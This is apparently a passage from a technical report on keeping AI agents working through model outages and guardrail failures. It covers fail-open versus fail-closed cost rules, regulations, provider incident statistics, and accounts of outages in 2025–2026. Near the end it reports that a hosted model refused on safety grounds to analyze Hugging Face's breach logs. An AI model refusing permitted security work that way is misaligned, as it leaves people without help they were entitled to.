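Which of these modes are available depends on what has failed. A backup model is the obvious choice when the provider fails, but it does not replace a missing guardrail. If the provider is down and there is no backup, read-only work mostly stops too, because no model can decide what to look up. The last four modes need only the harness, so they still work. When the guardrail has failed but the model still works, read-only mode often fits best, because the agent can prepare refunds that go out once the check returns. Read-only mode is still risky if the missing guardrail normally keeps private data out of replies.

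A read-only mode should follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice and list the tools the agent may use, not the ones it may not. Then if a developer adds a "cancel order" tool and forgets about degraded mode, the tool stays off, whereas a list of forbidden tools would leave it on.

An action can become outdated while it is queued. An employee may pay a waiting refund by hand, for example, so the harness has to look up the order again before releasing the request. It should also release the queue gradually, because a day's refunds arriving at once could overload the newly recovered guardrail.

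Handing work to people fails if too few are available, as happened at Waymo. Suppose a shop's agent produces 50 refunds an hour and an employee can review 30. After a three-hour outage, 60 refunds are waiting, and the last customer in line will wait another two hours. Sorting by urgency gets the urgent refunds reviewed sooner but doesn't shrink the backlog. A shop that plans to rely on people should compare what its staff can handle with the agent's busiest hour, not its average one.

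Checkpoints should be placed where stopping would leave the outside world in a consistent state. In the kettle case, the harness can safely stop before it requests the refund or after it sends the email, but not between the two.

Undoing gives the agent no new work, but it still requires actions that can go wrong. Restoring the previous version of a file is usually easy. Reversing the kettle refund would mean charging the customer's card again, which the shop may have no right to do, and the agent can't unsend an email. Undoing therefore works better for an agent's changes to its owner's files than for its dealings with outsiders.

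### The cost of an unchecked action

Suppose the guardrail in front of an action is down, and the harness can either let the action through or hold it until the guardrail returns. A simple cost comparison gives a rule. Let

- *h* be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are harmful,
- *c* the share of those that the guardrail would catch,
- *H* the cost of one harm,
- *D* the cost of delaying one action.

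Holding an action costs *D*. Letting it through adds an expected cost of *h* × *c* × *H*. The factor *c* is there because the guardrail misses some harmful actions anyway, and those will go through sooner or later whichever option the developer picks. The harness should therefore fail closed when

*h* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

For an agent with *h* = 0.1%, *c* = 90% and *H* = $5,000, the guardrail is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $4.50 per action. If a delay costs $1, holding the action (failing closed) is better by $3.50. If a delay costs $10, letting it through (failing open) is better by $5.50. Over 1,000 actions, failing open costs $4,500 on average, while failing closed costs $1,000 with the $1 delay and $10,000 with the $10 delay.

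The same agent can need different settings for different tools, because both *H* and *D* vary by action. Delaying a $40 refund by an hour does the shop little harm, but delaying a request to block a stolen credit card could do more harm than the guardrail would prevent.

*D* also grows with the length of the outage. If each hour of delay costs $1, holding an action is better than letting it through if the wait is under four and a half hours. The length of the wait is unknown at the start, so the plan needs a time limit after which a person reviews the queue.

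A backup check reduces the risk of continuing while the main guardrail is down. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* suggests simple pattern matching, stored verdicts for repeated requests or a smaller model running locally. Suppose such a check catches 80% of harmful actions, all of which the main guardrail would also have caught. Continuing during an outage then adds an expected loss of 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.8) × $5,000 = $0.50 per action, so the agent should keep going even when a delay costs only $1.

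### Where the averages mislead

The rule treats one harm of $5 million as equal to a thousand harms of $5,000, but a business can't always do so. If only one harmful action in a thousand does damage, and that one costs $5 million, the average *H* is still $5,000. At *D* = $10, the rule therefore still favors failing open. Over an outage of 10,000 actions, failing open saves $55,000 on average, but it also carries about a 0.9% chance of a $5 million loss, which would bankrupt many shops.

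The case for overriding the rule is clearest when an action could cause irreversible harm, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup. A delayed refund, by contrast, can still be sent the next day. For irreversible actions, a developer can disregard the averages and always fail closed, so that the agent never acts without a working guardrail, or set a hard limit on what the agent may do unchecked, such as allowing refunds up to $50 and no deletions.

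The second problem is that *h* may differ between an outage and a normal day. With *D* = $10, the rule switches to failing closed once *h* passes $10 ÷ (0.9 × $5,000), or about 0.22%, which is a little more than twice its normal value. If *h* rises tenfold, the missing guardrail costs $45 per action.

Such clusters can occur without an attacker. When the agent and its guardrail run on the same provider, one fault can both worsen the agent's output and stop the guardrail from checking it. A guardrail may also time out mainly on very long or unusual inputs, which may be the ones that confuse the agent. A corrupted price list can cause the same refund error in every run that reads it.

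Operators could estimate *h* from past outages, but few will have enough data. If an operator examines 1,000 actions from earlier outages and finds no harmful ones, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that *h* is below about 0.3%. The break-even point is 0.22%, so even with this clean record the operator couldn't tell whether *h* is above or below it.

Delays also cluster. Holding the first refund does the shop almost no harm, but the five-hundredth joins a long queue, and the customer waiting for it may call a support line already busy with other callers. Similarly, each additional stalled Waymo car made it harder for the rest to move. A developer who estimates *D* from a single delayed action will set it too low for a long outage, just as one who estimates *h* from normal days may set it too low for a fault.

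### Arguments over the default

Many faults will strike somewhere the developer never estimated anything, so the harness also needs a default.

Guardrail failures are easier to notice when the agent fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies here, because an agent that suddenly refuses every refund attracts attention within hours, while one that issues unchecked refunds may look healthy. But failing closed also turns every guardrail fault into an outage of the whole agent. As the availability arithmetic showed, a guardrail that must respond before the agent can act can roughly double the agent's downtime. The tianpan.co post describes a typical case, in which the model works all night but every request fails because a safety classifier has timed out. The post also notes that wrongly blocked users rarely complain and often just rephrase or leave, so scattered refusals can be harder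 to spot than a complete halt.

Repeated outages also put pressure on operators to weaken or remove the check. Saltzer and Schroeder had a related concern, and recommended making protection easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. Waymo's response to the blackout is a mild example of this pressure. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" and was now refining them. Its updates give cars more information about outages so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". That may well be the right correction, since the cars get better information as well as more freedom. But the same pressure could lead a shop to turn off its refund check after a few false alarms.

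The best answer to the objection is to make failing closed less disruptive. The shop can give the guardrail spare capacity, run it on a different provider from the agent's model, keep a simpler check in reserve and, when the guardrail fails, block only the tools that can do damage.

Failing open keeps the service available to customers, and for many low-stakes checks that benefit outweighs the expected harm. tianpan.co gives the example of a coding assistant whose output filter mostly catches accidentally exposed passwords, which might reasonably run unfiltered for ten minutes. But because nothing visibly breaks, it could end up running that way for ten weeks. The post recommends counting every bypass and raising an alert, which makes the failure visible but doesn't address the damage done before someone responds. A time limit helps reduce that damage, and keeping a list of unchecked actions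 lets the guardrail examine them once it recovers, but neither helps when an action is irreversible.

Fail-closed is therefore the safer default for tools that move money, delete data or send messages to outsiders, and fail-open is reasonable for tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix. Neither default is good enough for a tool whose delay could hurt someone, such as one that blocks a stolen card, so the developer needs to provide a backup check or a person on call.

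### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording lets developers choose the method. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Recital 75*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when something abnormal happens, but it gives no test for whether an interruption is safe.

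Article 15 will apply only to agents with high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists such uses, including sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. The list covers an agent that decides on loans but not one that issues refunds for kettles.

The requirements are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the requirements are unfinished. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management.

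The missing floor that Smith described is also a problem in rules for driverless cars. *ADS* (2026), a submission by the engineering society SAE to United Nations rule-makers, notes that the draft regulation doesn't require a report when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place. An agent's operator would likewise miss unsafe stops if its logs counted every halted run as a safe one.

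The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025. It requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service, such as a model that keeps answering but gives worse answers. A bank that runs such a function on a rented model would need a tested way to move the work elsewhere or bring it in-house.

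The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under one item, which The Art of Service reproduces in a compliance catalog, organizations should show that an AI system "can fail safely", particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. Under another, they should have contingency processes for failures in third-party data or AI systems that they consider high-risk. NIST's framework, DORA and Article 15 all let the organization choose between fail-open and fail-closed.

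## Incident statistics from model services

How well a degraded mode works depends on how long outages last and how often providers fail at the same time. The available figures come from providers' internal incident records, their public status pages and users' complaints.

### Serious incidents inside Microsoft

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Five engineers classified the incidents by cause. When the team relabeled 31 of them, the labels matched in about 90% of cases.

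| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common problems within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty deployment templates (26%), bad machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers (81%), invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts (33%) |

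Most of these incidents produced errors that a harness can detect. About 74% appeared as HTTP 500, 10% as 408 (a request that took too long), 9% as 503 and 3% as 429 (a rate limit). Rate limits may stop agents more often than the 3% suggests, because a provider that enforces a customer's quota has no reason to record an incident. In one case, the 408s were misleading because the platform's front end reported timeouts on long requests that the model later finished successfully. Repeating such a call costs money but is otherwise safe, because a model call by itself doesn't take actions such as issuing a refund.

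About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint (an address to which customers send requests), so another endpoint or region could often have taken over. But the sample covers only severity levels 2 and 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the worst, so it excludes any incidents at levels 0 and 1, which are probably the most likely to spread beyond one endpoint.

Automatic monitors detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. In 48% of cases, engineers made no change and at most watched until the problem cleared. They ended 28% with a hotfix (an urgent change to code or settings), 10% by adding capacity, 9% with a restart and 4% by rerouting traffic. These figures count only the first action that worked, so they don't show which fix would have been fastest.

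A follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, gives more detail on the same incidents. Monitors missed a third of the incidents that needed a hotfix, but less than a fifth of those that needed no action. The median time from onset to mitigation was 8 hours in April, 7 in May and 6 in June. The slowest 25% of incidents took more than 32, 49 and 12 hours respectively. The study doesn't report what share of requests failed during that time. This matters for agents because a harness that retries can get through a two-day fault affecting 1% of requests more easily than a one-hour fault affecting all of them.

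The best evidence for a particular fix comes from those 408 errors, which engineers tried to reduce by using streaming and similar techniques to stop the platform from cutting off long requests. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. If timeouts were independent, a coding run of 200 calls would have had a 0.4% chance of avoiding them at the February rate and a 98% chance at the May rate. After excluding periods of maintenance and added capacity, the follow-up credits the improvement solely to the new techniques. That conclusion is too strong for data from one selected customer with no comparison group, but streaming long replies is easy enough to be worth trying.

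### How AI services compare with other cloud services

The other internal study, also from Microsoft, is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Using records from June 2020 to February 2024, they compared hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents with an equal number from other cloud services, then examined a smaller set of severe cases in depth.

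| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents first reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, but Microsoft withheld the units, so the figures can't be converted to hours. The gap may have more to do with the services' age than with language models as such. About 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and they had far fewer distinct monitors per incident. If a harness switched providers on every alert, about one switch in nine would be unnecessary at this false-alarm rate.

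Among the severe cases, 49.8% involved degraded performance and 35.7% involved failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned bad output without an error. That group includes malfunctioning content filters (3.8% of all severe cases), which either let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. The 3.8% figure is the closest these studies come to a failure count for guardrails, but because it is a share of incidents, it doesn't give the chance that a filter is broken at any given moment.

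In the 2025 study of 156 incidents, invalid output caused by misconfiguration accounted for about 3% of the total. This lower share doesn't show an improvement, because one study sorted incidents by symptom and the other by cause.

### What status pages record

For other companies, the main evidence is what they publish. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses the outage and incident records of eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. The records include 542 incident reports and run from 2021 to August 2024 for OpenAI and from 2023 to August 2024 for the other two.

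The median incident took 1.23 hours to resolve on OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours on Anthropic's. The averages were higher, at 2.56 and 2.81 hours, because a few incidents lasted much longer. About 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's took more than a day. Only about 9% of Anthropic's incidents ended within ten minutes, so an agent that follows the backoff schedule described earlier would stop retrying after about a minute, before nearly all of them ended. An agent usually needs one of the degraded modes for incidents that reach a status page.

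These durations are approximate. They run from when the company begins investigating to when it declares the incident resolved. In one ChatGPT outage, users' complaints had been rising for about 26 minutes before the investigation began. The durations also include time spent confirming that the fix works, which made up 60% of the recorded time for OpenAI's API and 48% for Anthropic's. The service may have been working for much of this confirmation period.

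Incidents also came in clusters, with a median gap of about two days on both APIs but an average of more than five. They peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, so a US shop should expect outages when its agents are busy. Chu and colleagues suggest that failures are rare enough for customers to rely on infrequent checkpoints. That is reasonable for a long calculation, where a crash only means repeating work, but not for an agent that could stop after issuing a refund and before sending the email about it.

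### Failures that spread

About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three products that Chu and colleagues tracked: the API, the Claude chatbot and the developer console. At OpenAI, only 8% affected all four tracked products, and 58% affected just one. If a shop's employees planned to use the Claude chatbot whenever the agent's API failed, they would often have found both down. The figures don't show how often two models on the same API fail together, which matters when an agent and its guardrail use different models from one company.

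Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that one company can serve as another's backup, but their evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's API had outages on 25 days, and OpenAI's API also had one on only 1 of those days (4%). With so few days, the true rate could be as high as 20%. In the earlier availability calculation, sharing a tenth of downtime raised the combined downtime about twentyfold.

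The chatbots' outages overlapped more. ChatGPT had outages on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did, or 24%, compared with 11% of days overall. This could be chance or reflect the weekday peaks that both services share. More recently, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents within hours of each other on September 3, 2026, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no documented common cause.

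### Newer figures, to October 2026

*AIDA* (2026) describes a registry of incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry has 8,189 raw entries, or 5,868 after removing duplicates, of which 2,977 are verified. Anthropic had 303 incidents that were relevant to developers and lasted between an hour and a day, roughly one every two days. OpenAI had 175, roughly one every four days. OpenAI's incidents lasted longer on average, at about 5 hours compared with just under 3 for Anthropic's.

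Incident time can far exceed downtime. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counted 55 Anthropic incidents totaling about 282 hours, or 42% of the month. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Both figures can be right, because many incidents raise the error rate on a few models without stopping the whole service.

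As of early September, Notebookcheck found 90-day uptime of 99.5% for Anthropic's API and 99.94% for OpenAI's, or about 11 hours and 1.3 hours of downtime. The three largest cloud companies averaged about 99.97% in 2024, according to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*. At that rate, a service would be down for about 39 minutes in 90 days.

User complaints rose sharply over the same period. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarizes an analysis by Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects problem reports from the public. Ookla counted the days on which a service's US reports exceeded ten times its own daily median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the combined count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

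Some of that increase may come from the service gaining users. If a service's audience triples, the same fault can produce three times as many complaints, so more days will pass the threshold when the median includes earlier months with fewer users, even if the service is no less reliable. So we can conclude from the data that more people noticed failures, but not that Claude failed 8.5 times as often.

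### Why the counts disagree

The sources have different thresholds for what counts as an incident. Microsoft's internal system held hundreds of thousands of AI incidents, including minor ones and false alarms, while the status pages of three other companies yielded 542 reports. Companies also differ in how much they publish. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) collected 127 public reports from Microsoft's Azure for 2019 to 2024 and 2,186 from Google Cloud for 2016 to 2021. Google's cloud is unlikely to have failed 17 times as often. A company that publishes every small fault will look less reliable than one that publishes only large ones.

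Status pages can also lag behind user reports or miss a problem altogether. On September 3, complaints on Downdetector spiked before the official entries appeared. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes describes an earlier case in which news outlets reported errors in ChatGPT three days before the disruption that OpenAI acknowledged. However, user complaints can include faults that aren't the provider's. Downdetector received about 500 reports for Gemini on September 3, although Google posted no outage notice. Complaints also come mostly from people using an app, so when an agent's API call fails overnight, nobody may be watching to report it.

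Availability percentages hide differences between customers. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) states that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. Suppose a model handles 5% of a provider's traffic and is down for 10 hours. A traffic-weighted average would show half an hour of downtime, but an agent that depends on that model would be without it for all 10 hours.

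The availability calculation that Chu and colleagues describe also discounts partial outages, counting each minute as 0.3 of a minute. By their data, Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of outage, all of it partial, which counted as 502 minutes. An agent whose requests all failed during those outages would have lost the full 1,675 minutes.

### Failures that never become incidents

All these sources count service failures but don't measure the harm to customers. An hour-long outage might leave a shop with 40 refunds waiting safely in a queue, or with 40 customers who received refunds but no email. The shop's harness might also have switched to a backup without any customer noticing. The provider's record would be the same in all three cases. To measure the harm, researchers would need logs from the companies that run agents.

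The records also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. A burst of HTTP 500 errors triggers a monitor, and a dead chatbot sends people to Downdetector, but a mistaken $400 refund for a $40 kettle does neither. Chen and colleagues note that users often discover invalid output, so the 14.5% in their study is a share of noticed failures, not of all failures. Outsiders also have trouble tracing causes, because only about 6% of the public reports that Chu and colleagues studied included an explanation written after the incident.

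Both internal studies cover only Microsoft, so another company's mix of failures could be quite different. A shop also runs many of its guardrails itself, so a refund check that crashes on the shop's own server won't appear in any provider's statistics.

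## Outages that stopped automated work

Incident statistics leave out what happens to an agent that loses its model in the middle of a job. News reports and companies' accounts of particular outages provide some of this information, but they describe causes in much more detail than damage.

### The morning of September 3, 2026

On September 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all failed within the same few hours. The table gives Pacific times from the companies' notices and statements. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) add the times when the faults began.

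| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down on the web, in its apps and on its API |
| 7:43 | A routing error starts blocking some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| 7:58 | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | All Claude models except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are back to their normal error rates |
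| 9:16 | The last Claude models recover |
| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| 10:07 | Grok recovers |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three services were all affected at once for 93 minutes, which matches the time from 7:43 to 9:16. That figure is right only if ChatGPT was failing throughout, but the routing error covers just 34 of those minutes. Xinhua reports that OpenAI recorded another period of errors later, but doesn't give its length.

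Some requests to Google's Gemini probably failed too, but the evidence for a broad outage is weak. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a rise in user complaints and in API failures seen by outside monitors between about 7:45 and 8:15. Google posted no incident. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) noted that the complaints were already falling by 8:49, and one developer complained online that Gemini was the only coding model still available.

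A harness able to switch providers or models might have kept working through much of the morning. The Claude and Grok APIs both failed, but OpenAI listed only fifteen components of ChatGPT and four of Codex as affected, not its API. An agent that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's may therefore have kept running, while a programmer who switched by hand from Claude Code to Codex could have found both down. Switching between Claude models would also have helped, since an agent tied to Opus 5 may have waited 51 minutes longer than one that could use Fable 5.1.

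Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, quoted a notice from the coding tool Cursor that service was degraded for its automations, cloud agents, code-review agents and all its Grok models. In its closing notice, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex remotely might need to pair their phones with it again, so their recovery could require a manual step.

The remaining evidence is anecdote or prediction. Programmers joked on X about having nothing to work with. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* said downtime can cause problems such as lost revenue and delayed decisions, but didn't measure either. Nobody measured how many agent runs stalled, how many replies broke off partway or how much work people finished by hand.

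### Chance, a shared data center or displaced users

ChatGPT and Claude outages should sometimes overlap by chance. Notebookcheck gives 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for the Claude website. If their outages were independent, both would be down for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about 3 minutes in 90 days. At that rate, a 34-minute overlap would occur about once every three years. If all outages fell within a 40-hour working week, which exaggerates the real weekday pattern, it would occur about once every nine months.

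Smaller incidents overlap far more often. At the rates in the AIDA registry, incidents of an hour or more at Anthropic and OpenAI would coincide more than once a month. The overlap between ChatGPT and Claude could therefore be a coincidence.

Claude's and Grok's failures began seven minutes apart, which is harder to explain by chance. Even if Claude has an incident every two days, the chance that one starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 200. That figure somewhat overstates how surprising the timing is, because people calculate such odds only after noticing a coincidence.

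In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceXAI blamed the September outage on a failure at its "Memphis compute center" and apologized to unnamed "compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic called its own problem an "infrastructure issue" and named no supplier.

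A fault in Memphis is the best explanation for this pair of outages, but if Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* attributes the deal partly to the building's uneven construction, which made it unsuitable for a larger training cluster. One fault could still have stopped both services if it hit something the machines share, such as a power supply or network connection. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would fit with an outage that raised error rates on only some models.

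Another theory is that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ITPro found users on X suggesting this, and Tauschek adds that automatic retries and failover could have the same effect. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But OpenAI said the cause was a routing error. Extra traffic doesn't normally cause one, although it can worsen the effects by using up spare capacity.

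Displaced traffic fits Gemini's case better, because Gemini's reported trouble, from about 7:45 to 8:15, coincided almost to the minute with ChatGPT's routing error. People may have switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Some may instead have blamed every AI service at once, although that wouldn't explain the failed API calls. Hourly traffic figures from Google and OpenAI could settle the question.

A shared cloud failure seems an unlikely cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. However, failures at these companies affected several AI services at once in 2025.

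### Three failures underneath the models

In June 2025, Google issued a quota policy update that contained blank fields. Tauschek writes that Google's systems copied the update around the world within seconds. The blanks triggered a bug in Service Control, a layer that handles requests to Google's APIs, and many of those APIs returned errors for about three hours.

Several Cloudflare products then failed too. Cloudflare's data store, Workers KV, relied on another company's storage, which failed during the Google incident. The core network stayed up, but other services had problems for 2 hours and 28 minutes, including Workers AI, which runs models for customers. A business that ran its agent's model on Google Cloud and its guardrail on Workers AI could have lost both, even though it bought them from different companies.

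The October 2025 failure began in us-east-1, Amazon's group of data centers in Northern Virginia. An automated system there maintains the DNS records, which computers use to look up each service's network address. A race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes finish in an unlucky order, left the record for Amazon's DynamoDB database empty. Programs could no longer find the database, which also disrupted the services that start new servers, distribute traffic and check identities.

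The incident disrupted products including ChatGPT and the messaging service Slack. It lasted more than 14 hours, partly because backlogs and unstable health checks slowed recovery after the database was restored, much as in the metastable failures described earlier. It also disrupted call-center systems that run on Amazon's cloud, so a shop that planned to have staff take over refunds from its agent could have lost both the agent and the staff's tools.

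The November 2025 failure began at Cloudflare. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its Bot Management product, which tries to tell people from automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems distributed the oversized file across its network, where it crashed the software that handles traffic. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took almost six. ChatGPT was among the sites that people couldn't reach. In a failure like this, the model may be running normally while requests fail on the way to it, so switching to another model behind the same network doesn't help.

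Having machines in many places gave little protection in June and November, because the companies sent the same bad data everywhere. In October the fault was regional, but too many other services depended on that region. A backup in a second region would have helped only if it didn't depend on the first.

An outage can also disable the system meant to report it. In 2017, an Amazon operator accidentally removed too many servers from the S3 storage service, and recovery took more than four hours. The console for Amazon's status dashboard relied on S3. Netflix stayed up because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the loss of components. An agent's alerts should likewise run outside the cloud they monitor, or the person who is supposed to take over may never hear about the problem.

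These accounts record which products failed and for how long, but include no figures for interrupted agent runs. They show that using two suppliers doesn't guarantee two independent services. Tauschek recommends recording the cloud, region, network, login provider and other dependencies behind each model. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that staff can finish the same task without new permissions or rebuilt prompts. An agent's operator could also run that test on the harness, then repeat it with a whole cloud region blocked.

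### Repeated failures inside OpenAI

A provider's own systems can also cause an outage. On March 4, 2026, a circuit breaker that worked as intended caused about 30 minutes of higher error rates in OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI (2026), the breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. Engineers had to reassign the capacity by hand.

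An agent's operator could make the same mistake by releasing all queued refunds at once after an outage. OpenAI's planned fixes include a safeguard against running queued actions in large batches after a long pause.

On the night of June 2, a different fault caused Codex requests to fail for about two and a quarter hours with a 429 error, the code for too many requests. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that these rejections were incorrect. A harness that treats every 429 as an exhausted quota might have stopped the run or prompted its owner to buy more credit, neither of which would have helped. Replies on the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for developers, also took longer than usual to begin, which could have caused timeouts in harnesses with short time limits.

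Four more outages followed in July, within twelve days.

| Date | Pacific time | What went wrong | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | 4:39–5:19 p.m. | A routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of OpenAI's capacity | ChatGPT's website |
| July 19 | 7:08–8:05 a.m. | Cloud maintenance made one region's copy of a database unavailable | ChatGPT and some Codex requests |
| July 23 | 7:44 a.m.–2:26 p.m. | A supplier's maintenance system removed network routes by mistake | ChatGPT, Codex, the API and file features |
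| July 25 | 1:59–2:50 and 4:24–4:58 a.m. | OpenAI installed a configuration that didn't work with an internal service | ChatGPT, Codex and the API |

The July 14, 2026 outage probably stopped few agents, because OpenAI's account describes problems only on the ChatGPT website. The other outages affected automated work and exposed weaknesses in the systems meant to contain failures. On July 19, according to OpenAI's account of that outage, the region's remaining database capacity couldn't handle the full load. Automatic failover didn't move enough traffic elsewhere, so protective controls began rejecting requests. Recovery began after engineers started redirecting traffic by hand.

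On July 23 and July 25, the service recovered and then failed again. OpenAI's account of July 23, 2026 attributes the second failure to the supplier's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic, which activated across more regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI's services needed. Two days later, engineers rolled back the faulty configuration, but a bug kept them from blocking it properly. According to OpenAI's account of July 25, 2026, an automated system then reinstalled it, and the second outage began 94 minutes after the first ended.

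During these relapses, a circuit breaker that closes after one successful trial call would send every waiting agent back to a service that is about to fail again. Staying on a backup for an hour after recovery would have avoided at most part of the trouble on July 23 and none of the second outage on July 25. Since nobody can know how long to wait, the harness should save a checkpoint before it returns to the main provider and be ready to switch away again. It could also move short, reversible jobs back first.

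The most specific evidence about stalled agents comes from another OpenAI outage, in which a deployment accidentally removed a file needed for routing requests. Successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and retries added to the traffic. OpenAI also reported errors when users of Codex's cloud version tried to create tasks or pull requests, which are proposals to merge finished code into a project. An agent could therefore finish its changes but be unable to submit them, just as the kettle agent can issue a refund and then fail to send the email.

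OpenAI's write-ups give error rates or lists of affected products. They don't report how many coding tasks failed, resumed correctly or ran twice, so they can't show whether customers' harnesses handled the outages properly.

### Losing a model that still works

The outages so far were all technical faults that ended within a day. A government or the provider can also decide to make a model unavailable, and then waiting for a repair is the wrong plan.

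On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5% availability would accumulate in roughly ten years.

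An agent can't sensibly keep retrying for 19 days, and most queued work would be worthless by the end. For example, a customer won't wait that long for a kettle refund. Partly finished work would also become harder to resume as logins and idempotency keys expired. The practical choices are to switch to a different model, hand the work to a person, or end the service in a planned way.

The withdrawal covered two models, so the nearest substitutes were Anthropic's less advanced ones. A customer could have switched to them without a new contract, but this might not have saved much rewriting. An agent built around the strongest model may depend on it for long plans or difficult tool calls, and a developer can find this out only by testing the agent on a weaker model. A second provider would help more if the whole company were affected, although one government order could also cover several providers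 in the same country. There are no published figures for how many agents stopped in June or how well their replacements worked.

About a month later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, lost the use of a model for a narrower reason. After a security breach, it asked a commercially hosted model to analyze the attack logs, and the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) describes the incident and notes that because the company could run GLM on its own machines, it also didn't have to send the logs or stolen credentials to an outside provider.

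For a harness, a refusal differs from an outage because the service is still running, and resending the same logs will probably produce another refusal. A backup model from another hosted provider could also refuse if its safety rules are similar. For this kind of work, security teams need a backup with different rules as well as different servers, and they should test it on realistic logs before an attack.

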